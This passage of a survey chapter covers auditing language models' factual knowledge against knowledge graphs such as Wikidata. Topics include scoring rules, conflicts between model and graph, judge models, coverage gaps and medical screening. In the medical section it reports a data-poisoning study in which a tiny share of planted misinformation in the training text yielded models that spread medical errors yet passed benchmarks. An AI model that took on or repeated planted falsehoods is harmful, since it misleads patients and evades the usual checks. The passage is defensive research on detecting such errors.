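In link prediction, filtering can't correct for true answers that the graph lacks, and the effect can be large. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, trained a program on FB15k-237 and asked which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test set had two answers, swimming and sailing. Both had a filtered rank of 5, which gives a mean reciprocal rank of 0.20. But the four sports ranked above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also part of those Games. Adding these and two more missing sports to the test set raised the score to 0.82. The researchers looked for missing answers only among the first 30 predictions, so any true answers further down would lower the corrected score.

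They also worked out how large the effect should be in general. Let N be the number of true answers to a question, β the share of them missing from the graph, and ℓ the chance that the program recognizes a true answer. If the program puts the answers it accepts on top in random order, then:

Expected mean reciprocal rank ≈ [ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] ÷ [β(N + 1)]

If a question has 43 true answers and 35% of them are missing from the graph, a program that recognizes 70% of true answers would score about 0.19. Even a perfect program would score only 0.22, because about 15 missing answers can rank above each test answer. If the graph were complete, a program's score would roughly equal the share of true answers it recognizes.

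When scores are this close together, the weaker of two programs can easily come out ahead by chance. In this example, keeping that risk below 5% takes at least 1,140 questions if the programs' values of ℓ differ by 0.05, and 28,500 if they differ by 0.01. More questions don't solve the problem if one program is especially good at finding facts the graph lacks, because its expected score is then lower than that of an equally strong program. This could easily happen with language models, which learn from far more text than any graph covers.

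To test the theory, Yang and colleagues needed a graph with no gaps, so they generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 people and 192,532 facts. They removed facts at random and compared 18 versions of four programs on the full and reduced graphs. As predicted, scores on the reduced graph rose more and more slowly as the programs improved, and some stronger programs scored below weaker ones. Measures that give less weight to the top ranks, such as the average of 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), lessened both problems but did not eliminate them.

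The researchers acknowledge that a family tree follows stricter rules than a general graph. Their argument also applies only to questions with several true answers. France has only one capital, so if the graph lists Paris, no other correct answer can be missing. Missing statements should therefore affect an audit made up mostly of single-answer questions much less than they affect the example with 43 answers.

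### When closed-world scoring is good enough

The case for closed-world scoring is mainly practical. A program can apply it to millions of statements, and two teams that use the same copy of the graph and the same matching procedure will get the same score. Yang and colleagues say that checking every prediction by hand is impossible for large graphs. Researchers working on link prediction have little alternative to treating missing triples as false, because graphs contain almost no triples marked false. Hoyt and colleagues note that researchers therefore pick some unknown triples at random and label them false. If two versions of a model answer the same questions about birthplaces, gaps in the graph will usually affect both scores similarly, so the comparison can still be fair.

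Critics object that the rule penalizes a model for making true statements that the graph lacks. Suppose a second model outputs only 500 triples, all about famous subjects. Of these, 400 are true, and all 400 are in the graph. Its closed-world precision is 80%, twice the first model's 40%, even though 90% of the first model's triples are true and only 80% of the second's are. Training models to raise this score would teach them to leave out anything the graph lacks.

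An auditor cannot adjust the score with a single correction for missing facts. Among BERT's confident predictions that were missing from Wikidata, those about native languages were correct far more often than those about producers, so the correction would have to differ between relations, and probably between models.

The practical argument therefore supports using closed-world scores to track a model between versions on a fixed set of questions, preferably with single-valued relations. The critics' argument applies to audits that compare what different models write freely, or that report how often a model is wrong. In those audits, the auditor should publish the bounds and an estimate from a random sample of the undecided statements. In the example, the closed-world score counts 600 statements as false, but only 100 were.

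## Deciding which is wrong when model and graph disagree

A conflicting entry gives the auditor more evidence than a missing one, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) used a program to check 76 of GPT-4.1's statements about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War against Wikidata. The program confirmed 36 of them (47.4%), found no entry for 13, could not translate one relation, and reported contradictions for the other 26. The researchers checked these 26 by hand and found that 24 were correct statements that the program had looked up under the wrong entity. If those 24 are counted as correct and the 14 undecided statements are left out, 60 of the remaining 62 statements (96.8%) were correct.

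### What causes a conflict

Entity-linking errors caused almost all the conflicts in that test. For example, a search for "Hamlet" returned a 1948 film instead of the play, so the program could not confirm that Shakespeare wrote the play. Only 9 of 18 statements about authorship passed, compared with 20 of 21 birth and death years. These figures are approximate, because the counts by relation add up to 39 confirmed statements rather than 36. People's names can be just as hard to link. *Towards a Brazilian History Knowledge Graph* (2024), which links a historical dictionary to Wikidata, counts 46 possible matches for "Francisco Silva". In a small hand-checked sample of the dictionary's thematic entries, 34% of the automatic links were wrong.

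An auditor can measure linking errors before judging the model. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) treats each link as a triple that people can mark right or wrong, and estimates the accuracy of all links from a random sample. Even a low rate of linking errors can cause most of the conflicts between model and graph. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, of which 30 are false, and the program links 5% of the statements to the wrong entity. If every wrong link produces a conflict, about 49 true statements will look false, more than the 30 that are false.

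The relation can also be wrong. GPTKB 1.5 contains the triple (Connections, has method, tt0078588), where Connections is a television series and the object is its number in the film database IMDb. Ghosh and colleagues think the error probably came from the program that merged similar relations. GPT-4.1 may well have generated a correct number under a sensible relation, and the program then renamed the relation.

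Some conflicts arise because the world has changed and either the model or the graph is out of date. Garrido-Merchán and Puente describe a chatbot that still treated Pope Francis as alive about two weeks after his death. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Wikidata still placed the headquarters of the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos years after its 2019 move to San Jose. The auditor can put a date in the question, for example by asking where Roku had its headquarters in 2018. An outdated answer deserves its own label, because the remedy is newer information rather than a correction of something the model learned wrongly.

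Two values can also differ only in their level of detail. A model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, a locality of Kolkata, while the reference texts placed it in Kolkata. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes a question whose Wikidata answer is 112 to 158 days, while the Wikipedia article gives 131. The second value lies within the range, but the paper treats the two as a contradiction.

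In other cases the graph is wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that Wikidata credited the sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it instead of to Alberto Giacometti. It also found disputed entries, such as the country of a cape in Crimea. For these, an auditor should record a disagreement rather than an error on either side. Only 4 of the 119 changes to the paper's questions corrected a fact, while 64 reworded a question, for instance because it was unclear which Putnam was meant.

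Finally, the model may be wrong. When asked about the Donald L. Conner House, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong architect and the wrong town. After ruling out the other explanations, the auditor still has to check that the answer is stable enough to count as a belief.

### How often graphs are wrong

A conflict is stronger evidence against the model when the graph has fewer errors. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) use two hand-checked samples in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*. Of the 1,386 facts from YAGO, a general knowledge graph, 99% were correct, compared with 85% of the 9,344 from a 2015 version of DBpedia.

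The figures for Wikidata cover narrower problems. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites a finding that 0.24% of statements, more than a million, give one of several values for a relation but lack a required qualifier, though such statements may still be true. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, confirmed that some things in parts of Wikidata are in the wrong class or one that is too general, so Wikidata deserves particular suspicion when the conflict is about what kind of thing an entity is.

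Wikidata's editing history can help resolve a single conflict. Editors sometimes remove a bad statement or keep it but mark it as deprecated, and *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) uses both as signs of low quality. An auditor should ignore deprecated statements and check whether editors have since removed the statement that conflicts with the model.

A simple calculation shows how much the error rate matters. Let m be the share of the model's statements that are right and g the share of the graph's entries that are right. If their errors are independent and each question has one right answer, then, leaving aside cases where both are wrong:

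Odds that the model is right in a conflict = m × (1 − g) ÷ [(1 − m) × g]

When a model that is right 95% of the time disagrees with a graph that is 85% correct, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 in the model's favor, so an auditor who blamed the model for every such conflict would usually be wrong. If the graph is 99% correct, the odds are about 5 to 1 against the model. Both accuracy rates vary between relations, so the auditor should estimate them separately for birth dates, authors and so on.

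### Two collections and their accuracy

To settle a conflict, a program can search for relevant passages, and a person or a judge model can then decide whether they support the statement. The same method gives an estimate of how accurate a whole extracted knowledge base is. The two most recent GPTKB collections got very different results:

| | GPTKB 1.5 | GPTKB 2.0, checked by a person | GPTKB 2.0, checked by a judge model |
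|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples checked | 100 at each distance from the seed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Evidence | five search snippets from a fixed query | web sources | web search with the judge's own queries |
| Description of the subject | no | yes | yes |
| True | 75% | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 5.5% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 19.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% |

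If plausible triples count as correct, GPTKB 1.5 reaches 80.5% accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues compare its 75% with the 90.2% that GPT-4.1 scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. That comparison is weak because choosing among four answers is easier than stating a fact unprompted.

Most of the apparent drop in errors from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 in the table could come from the way the researchers checked, because the evidence and the judges changed along with the model. Hu and colleagues gave triples from GPTKB 2.0, without descriptions, to three judge models. Llama 4 Scout, which had to use fixed search queries, much like the judge for version 1.5, rated 79.9% true and 19.9% false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write their own queries, rated about as many true (76.2% and 83.9%) but only 1.7% and 1.4% false, and rated most of the rest plausible. So under roughly the same procedure,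 versions 1.5 and 2.0 are about five points apart in true triples and have nearly the same share of false ones.

The human check of GPTKB 2.0 also has a margin of error. For a share p of n randomly chosen triples, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n] = 1.96 × √(0.945 × 0.055 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.03

The true value therefore probably lies between about 91% and 98%, if the person judged every triple correctly. That is a big assumption, because the person was one of the researchers and agreed with a second researcher on 90 of the 100 triples they both rated. The second researcher rated 90% of those 100 true.

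In an earlier pilot for version 2.0, people rated 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true when they had no descriptions of the subjects. The pilot's margin of error is about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between this figure and 94.5%. The missing descriptions probably explain it, since the judge model's ratings fell by a similar amount without them.

GPT-4.1 itself has scored far above 75%. Garrido-Merchán and Puente checked 250 lines of its output by hand and found 99.6% correct. The lines covered famous subjects such as Plato and the French Revolution, and some only stated that something is a concept or that two concepts are related.

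Ghosh and colleagues also looked at what goes wrong. They checked triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify:

| Problem | Triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 32 (64%) | William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of a district in Ohio |
| Subject that is obscure, ambiguous or doesn't exist | 9 (18%) | a British army officer called John Stewart who died in 1811 |
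| Dubious relation | 9 (18%) | the "method" of Connections |

Only the first group clearly consists of model errors. The obscure subjects may be real, and the dubious relations probably come from merging relations. An auditor who counted all 50 as false beliefs could overstate the number by half.

Ghosh and colleagues also broke down accuracy by topic. It ranged from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for locations. Politics had the most false triples, 27.3%, with none rated plausible. They suggest that the model reflects polarized political debate. The result may instead be due to a tiny sample, since the figures for politics are exactly what 8 true and 3 false triples would give.

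Outside evidence also becomes scarce for obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* checked 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. The share rated true fell from 94% near the seed to 56% far from it, while the share rated false stayed below 2%. The paper concludes that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects, but the check can't show this, because any number of the unverifiable claims may be false.

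### The same evidence for every model

Giordano and Razniewski avoid some of these problems in BeQu, their 2026 benchmark, by collecting the evidence in advance and using one judge for all models. BeQu has 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, after filters that remove very short articles and ambiguous names. Each subject comes with its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. The test has three steps:

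1. The audited model gets an open request about a subject.
2. To measure precision, a program finds the ten most relevant passages for each triple, and the judge labels the triple as entailed, contradicted or neutral. If the passages conflict with one another, the label is neutral.
3. To measure recall, the judge decides whether the model's triples entail each reference triple. Another language model extracted these from the articles and search snippets, about 110 per subject.

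Giordano and Razniewski tried seven models as judges and chose Gemma 4 26B, partly because it was among those that agreed most with people. The 80% agreement breaks down into 84% for precision and 75% for recall. They also tested it on triples they already knew to be true or false. It accepted 91.5% of the triples taken from Wikipedia articles, but only 2.2% after a program had replaced their objects with objects from other subjects. This judge therefore rarely accepts false statements but rejects some true ones.

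They tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects, five times each. The table shows five of the results.

| Model | Entailed (precision) | Neutral | Contradicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 27.2% | 8.8% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.4% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 54.3% | 18.1% | 5.6% |

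Of the 20 models, GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall and the best F1 score, 0.45. No model stated more than 35% of the reference facts.

Precision alone is misleading. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 20 points in precision, but the shares of their triples that the evidence contradicts differ by only two points. The rest of the gap is neutral triples, some of which are true, like the one about the college in Rajarhat. For 19% of the neutral triples, the judge's explanation was that the passages did not explicitly state the fact. An auditor looking for false beliefs should start with the contradicted column.

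The low recall doesn't mean the models lack two thirds of the facts, because the prompt suggests 5 or 10 facts for less popular subjects, which can't cover 110 reference triples. Models also differ in how readily they answer. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects with little reasoning, but for only 15 with a lot of reasoning. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, possibly because its safety training discourages it from discussing individuals.

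BeQu also includes 100 subjects that Giordano and Razniewski made up, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "Gulf of Varennes". The right response is an empty list, and none of the three models they tested gave it every time:

| Model | Invented subjects it described | Triples about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

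Llama 4 Scout most often accepted nonexistent subjects as real, but DeepSeek V3.2 wrote about 45 triples for each one it accepted. A graph lookup would not flag these triples as conflicts, because the graph has no entry for the subject. Some of the subjects are less clear-cut. A model that names Apple as the maker of the "iPhone 19 Pro", for example, has made a reasonable inference about a future product.

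### Models as checkers of graphs

If graphs contain errors, a language model could help find them. Shami and colleagues tested this on the YAGO and DBpedia samples and on FactBench, a set of 2,800 facts, 46% of which a program had deliberately made false. They used four small open models and GPT-4o mini, all much less capable than current models. In the simplest version of the test, the model judged each fact from memory, while in another it first read passages from the web. The table gives F1 scores for Gemma 2, one of the open models, first for recognizing true facts and then for recognizing false ones.

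| Dataset | Facts that are true | From memory: true / false | With web passages: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.38 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 |

Web passages raised GPT-4o mini's score for true facts on FactBench from 0.52 to 0.91. On DBpedia they made Gemma 2 slightly worse at recognizing true facts, and they made checking up to ten times slower.

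The scores for false facts in YAGO are close to zero for every model. Shami and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward calling facts true. That doesn't fit all of their results, since Qwen 2.5, another open model, scored 0.42 for true facts, which means it failed to confirm almost three quarters of them. The main difficulty is that false facts are so rare, with only about 14 in YAGO's sample. A checker that caught all 14 and wrongly rejected just 5% of the true facts would raise about 69 false alarms, and its F1 score for false facts would be 0.29. Better models will raise fewer false alarms, but in a graph that is 99% correct, even a good checker mainly produces a list for people to review.

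Shami and colleagues also let the four open models vote, with a fifth model to break ties. On FactBench with web passages, the vote scored 0.91 and 0.89, the same as Gemma 2 alone. Voting protected against the weakest models but didn't reliably beat the best one, apparently because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

### Judges that share the model's errors

The value of a majority vote depends on whether the judges err independently. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they all learned the same mistakes from the same texts, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. A judge that relies on memory is the riskiest, because it may have learned a false statement from the same page as the audited model.

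Outside evidence reduces this risk only if it is independent. Shami and colleagues removed Wikipedia pages from the search results when checking facts from DBpedia, which comes from Wikipedia. BeQu deliberately includes the Wikipedia article, so it can give a model credit for repeating an error learned from Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. Models train on both statements in each contradiction, at least one of which needs correcting.

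GPT-5.1 also wrote the descriptions that the judge received for GPTKB 2.0, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these could bias the judge. If GPT-5.1 wrongly described someone as a chemist, the judge might be more likely to accept that the person studied chemistry. An auditor can take the description from Wikidata when the entity has an entry there, and otherwise include only enough detail to identify the subject.

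The term "judge model" has another meaning in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), where it refers to a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model would call a DBpedia statement true or false, or say that it doesn't know. This makes it practical to test a model on more than 10 million facts. But the classifier can't settle a conflict between DBpedia and the model, because it only predicts the model's answers and the correct answers still come from DBpedia.

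Errors that the model and the graph share never show up as conflicts. To find them, an auditor has to take a random sample of the statements on which the two agree and check it against sources that don't derive from Wikipedia, such as civil registers for birth dates or company filings for headquarters.

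## What knowledge graphs leave unchecked

To check a statement in Wikidata, an auditor needs an entry for its subject, a relation that fits, and a recorded value. Each requirement excludes some of a model's statements, so the share that a graph can check is a product:

Share checked = share with the subject in the graph × share of those with a fitting relation × share of those with a recorded value

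Hu and colleagues measured something close to the first factor, the share of entities that Wikidata covers. Of the entities they sampled from GPTKB 2.0, a collection of statements from GPT-5.1, 36.8% had no Wikidata entry and 63.2% did. The study looked only at entities, so the other two figures used here are invented. If Wikidata had a fitting relation for 70% of the statements about the entities it covers, and a value in 60% of those cases, it could be used to check 0.632 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 27%, of what the model stated.

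### Different subjects and relations

Wikidata is far larger than any collection extracted from a model, but much of it covers things that rarely appear in models' output. The counts in the table come from Ghosh and colleagues.

| | Wikidata | GPTKB 1.5 (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 113 million | 6.1 million |
| Statements | 1.62 billion | 100 million |
| Largest class | scholarly articles, 38% | people, 19% |
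| Next largest | people, 10%; astronomical objects, 7% | films and companies, about 2% each |

By July 2026, Wikidata had 45.5 million entries for scholarly articles and 77.3 million for everything else. An auditor who drew test questions from random entries would ask about a scholarly article more than a third of the time. *DivinWD* (2026), a dataset of over 1.2 million of these articles, documents systematic biases in which research Wikidata covers. In a dissertation on Wikidata's editing history, Farda Sarbas (2024) found that content was spread unevenly across subjects and that bots often imported it from Wikipedia.

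In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikidata, finished moving the scholarly articles to a separate query service to relieve its servers. In *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, Bluerasberry (2026), an editor who works on the scholarly data, says the two services are too difficult to combine in practice. Bluerasberry also complains that Wikidata has turned away large contributions since 2015 for lack of capacity. If so, some gaps in the graph are due to old software, which the foundation plans to replace by summer 2027.

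GPT-4.1 and Wikidata also differ in the relations they use. GPT-4.1 used "notable work" in 1.5 million triples and "notable for" in almost a million. Such relations depend on someone's judgment of what matters, and they are much less prominent in Wikidata. An auditor may be able to confirm from Wikidata that Turing worked as a codebreaker, but not that he is notable for it.

An auditor can avoid unmatched relations by giving the model a list of permitted ones. Giordano and Razniewski tried this on GPT-5.4 with relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages. Listing the relations in the prompt, rather than only asking for Schema.org relations, raised precision from 70.9% to 83.9% but cut recall from 22.2% to 11.7%. Many of the lost statements are probably ones the auditor could not have looked up, so the audit leaves fewer statements unchecked but covers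 less of what the model believes.

### Obscure entities

Entities missing from Wikidata are somewhat more likely than others to be rare in the model's output. In Hu and colleagues' sample, 89% of the missing entities occurred fewer than five times in GPTKB 2.0, and 62.5% occurred only once. Of all entities in the collection, 83.6% occur fewer than five times. These figures imply that Wikidata lacks about 39% of the entities that occur fewer than five times and 25% of the more frequent ones.

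Most of the missing entities seem to be real. Web sources confirmed that 90.5% of them exist, compared with 96% of entities in the whole collection. These percentages don't measure how accurate the unchecked statements are, because a minor actor can exist without having appeared in the films the model lists.

In GPT-4.1's collection, entities further from the seed were harder to find in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues found an average of 43% of them at each step, yet the triples' accuracy stayed at about 75%. With 100 triples checked at each distance, the margin of error is eight to nine points, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed.

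Tests based on questions seem to contradict this. For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, research and general facts. They ranked the entities by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity, so the "head" contains a few famous entities and the "tail" contains many obscure ones, including more than 99.9% of films. The models could answer "unsure".

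| GPT-4's answers | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| Wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Unsure or empty | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Correct, as a share of questions answered | 63% | 63% | 54% |

GPT-4 answered less than half as many questions correctly in the tail as in the head, mainly because it was unsure more often. The share of its attempted answers that were correct, shown in the last row, fell much less. That share is the fairer comparison with an extracted collection, since an open request also lets a model leave out what it doesn't know. A model can thus know far fewer facts about obscure entities and still be right about as often when it states one.

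This depends on the model abstaining when it lacks the fact. Llama 2 70B answered a larger share of questions wrongly in the tail (38.6%) than in the head (30.3%), and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 35% in the head to 14% in the tail.

Giordano and Razniewski found both patterns in newer models when they grouped subjects by their number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24.2% for the least popular group to 38.7% for the most popular, while its precision rose only from 75.7% to 79.2%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose more, from 51.2% to 63.0%. Even the least popular subjects had a Wikipedia article and at least ten Wikidata statements, so these results may not hold for entities that Wikidata lacks.

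### Languages, regions and dates

Models keep failing on rare, specialist, cultural and time-bound facts, according to a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Knowledge graphs probably have sparse coverage in many of the same areas.

GPT-4.1's collection came from English prompts, and 91.5% of it is in English. Americans account for 31.5% of its nationality statements and Chinese people for about 1%, although China has 17.6% of the world's population. Wikidata has about five men for every woman, while GPTKB 1.5 has 1.16 women for every man. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of deliberate debiasing, but GPT-4.1's output includes a gender for only about 22% of people and may include it more often for women. In GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues counted 70,000 men and 34,000 women. An auditor should therefore report how many statements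 about each group could be checked against the graph, as well as how many were right.

A Wikidata identifier is the same in every language, so one triple can supply questions in many languages. A model's answers may still depend on how the question introduces the entity. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) tested nine open models on 1,742 facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Some questions were direct, while others introduced the entity through a short story, such as one about a business traveler who needs to fill in forms in a country's official language. In all five languages, the models generally did worse on the questions with stories.

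A model and Wikidata can also disagree because the model's training data ends at a cutoff date, while volunteers edit Wikidata every day. GPTKB 1.5 has 232 death dates in 2024, few of them from June onward, which fits GPT-4.1's stated cutoff of June 1. Giordano and Razniewski judged that facts about 25 of 100 sampled entities were likely to change, possibly soon.

A recent copy of Wikidata, with statements that became true after the model's cutoff date removed, is usually better for an audit than a copy from the cutoff date. Editors often add facts years late, so the older copy would lack many that the model had already learned. However, this filtering works only for statements with dates.

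### Beliefs that don't fit into a triple

Some gaps would remain even if editors filled in every entry. Qualifiers can express simple conditions, such as the air pressure at which water boils at 100 °C. The table gives harder cases, written with improvised relations and qualifiers that Wikidata may not have.

| Kind | Sentence | Closest triple, with qualifiers | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | If the river passes four meters, the city closes the bridge. | (bridge, status, closed; condition: river above 4 m) | without the qualifier, the bridge is closed now |
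| Causal | Smoking causes lung cancer. | (lung cancer, has cause, smoking) | the size of the risk is missing, and most smokers never get lung cancer |
| Quantitative | Chemnitz is 75 kilometers from Dresden. | (Chemnitz, distance, 75 km; from: Dresden) | it needs another qualifier for the route |
| Procedural | Cool a burn under running water for 20 minutes, then cover it. | (burn, treatment, cooling; duration: 20 minutes; followed by: covering) | longer procedures need a chain of triples |
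| Degree of confidence | Homer probably came from Ionia. | (Homer, place of birth, Ionia; certainty: probable) | the graph's qualifier would reflect scholars' confidence, not the model's |
| Disputed | Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea. | (Crimea, claimed by, Russia) and (Crimea, claimed by, Ukraine) | the claim that the model accepts is missing |
| Moral | It is wrong to break a promise for money. | (breaking a promise, moral status, wrong; motive: money) | no graph entry could settle it |
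| About itself | This conversation is a test, and nobody will act on my answer. | (this conversation, instance of, test) | the conversation has no entry, and the next one may not be a test |

The quantitative example, from GPTKB 2.0, is the easiest to repair. GPT-5.1 produced the triple (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), which puts one of the two cities into the name of the relation. An auditor could separate Dresden from the relation name and calculate the distance from the cities' coordinates. The straight-line distance is about 62 kilometers, so the model would seem to be wrong, although 75 is close to the distance by road.

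A knowledge graph can list rival accounts of a disputed matter, but an auditor who accepts any one of them as correct won't notice when a model has learned only one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests for this with 1,094 questions about obscure facts that have several documented accounts. Open models with fewer than ten billion parameters gave all the accounts in 5.5% of cases on average, and the best open model with over a trillion parameters did so in 52.4%.

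The auditor can check only the facts around a moral judgment, such as which philosophers held a view. A model's beliefs about itself are partly checkable, because a graph can record who developed the model and when. But no graph records whether a given conversation is a test, or what will happen if the model refuses a request. To check those beliefs, an auditor has to set up the situation so that they know the answer without the graph.

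### Specialist graphs, texts and encyclopedias

Using a specialist graph changes the method least. A biomedical graph can link a drug to the proteins it acts on, and a legal graph can link a statute to the acts that amended it. Such graphs can be much denser than Wikidata within their field, and where experts keep a list complete, the auditor can treat a claim missing from it as false. The auditor loses breadth and is still limited to triples. A single link between a drug and a disease omits the dose, the patient's kidney function and any other drugs the patient takes, all of which can affect whether the drug is safe for that patient.

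Reference texts can express conditions, causes and sequences of steps. They also contain more facts. In BeQu, the average subject's Wikipedia article yielded about 17 reference triples, and web search snippets yielded another 94. But an auditor can't easily tell when to stop collecting texts. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 web documents contain 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. The auditor also gives up exact lookups and has to rely on a judge model to read the texts.

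*LLMPEDIA* also changes what the models produce, having them write encyclopedia articles instead of triples. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and a DeepSeek model and a Llama model wrote about 120,000 each. A judge model checks up to ten claims from each sampled article. The search for evidence uses only the subject's name, so the article can't influence the results.

The results show roughly how much outside references can check. Of 1,000 random subjects from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, 56.7% had a Wikipedia article. For those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. If every subject counts equally, Wikipedia alone could therefore confirm or contradict about 39% of the claims. Searching 133 selected websites for the remaining subjects brings the total to about 58%. Wikidata has entries for many more subjects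 than Wikipedia but records much less about most of them, so it could probably check a smaller share of the claims than Wikipedia and the websites together.

Articles also preserve framing that triples lose. When the researchers had models write about Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia from different political viewpoints, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative ones. Precision differed by at most 3.6 points between viewpoints on the same topic and model, so an auditor who looked only at precision would have missed most of the difference.

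But the checking step discards much of what the articles add, because the judge extracts only claims with a single predicate and leaves out opinions, hypotheticals and instructions. For many moral, conditional and procedural beliefs, *LLMPEDIA* therefore gives an auditor text to read but no verdict on its accuracy.

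## What such an audit can do for oversight

Someone who oversees a model usually has a narrower concern than its overall accuracy. The model might give patients false advice, contain a falsehood that somebody planted, or say things it doesn't believe, or a web service might run a different model from the one it advertises. Comparing the model's statements with a reference helps with all of these problems, but more with some than others.

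### Screening medical answers

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. When they replaced 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation, the resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. Yet these models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical models.

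The researchers then screened the models' outputs against biomedical knowledge graphs. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team is based, says the screen works with any model and runs on consumer hardware in near real time.

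The false alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, because precision depends on how much of the screened material is harmful. If half of the test material was harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless half. If a hospital screened 10,000 answers at that rate and 100 of them were harmful, the screen would catch 92 of those but wrongly flag about 2,200 harmless ones.

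Other systems rarely flag true claims but miss many false ones. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes one that splits medical answers into single claims and checks each of them. Across four question sets, it caught only 46% to 78% of the false claims but correctly passed 96% to 100% of the true ones.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, show in detail how a graph check can work on free text. Their program, FAITH, uses a medical graph with 3.4 million concepts and goes through four steps:

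1. A language model turns the answer into triples, such as (dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis).
2. The program links both entities to the graph. If it can't, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score.
3. It finds the shortest path between the two entities in the graph.
4. It scores the claim on that path and averages the scores of all claims in the answer.

Score of a claim = S ÷ (cost of first step + cost of second step + …)

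S is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. A step carries a larger penalty if its relation rarely occurs together with the claim's relation, or if it leads to a very general concept. A claim can therefore get a good score without its own entry in the graph. But a path shows only that two things are connected. A drug that treats a disease and one that worsens it are both connected to it, so the score depends on the similarity of the relations to distinguish them.

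Twenty clinicians rated answers to 16 questions, and their ratings correlated with FAITH's scores at 0.70. They also marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. FAITH identified these claims with 65% precision and 59% recall, and in 83.6% of cases the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. Reviewers could use these scores to decide which claims to check first, but the scores are not accurate enough to replace reviewers. Deleting a fifth of the graph's concepts or adding false links made the results worse.

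*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checks against biomedical knowledge bases as one of several layers of protection, on the grounds that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety. Results from the poisoned models support this reasoning. But these checks apply to what a model writes, whether or not the model believes it, and they don't correct its false beliefs.

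### Planted beliefs

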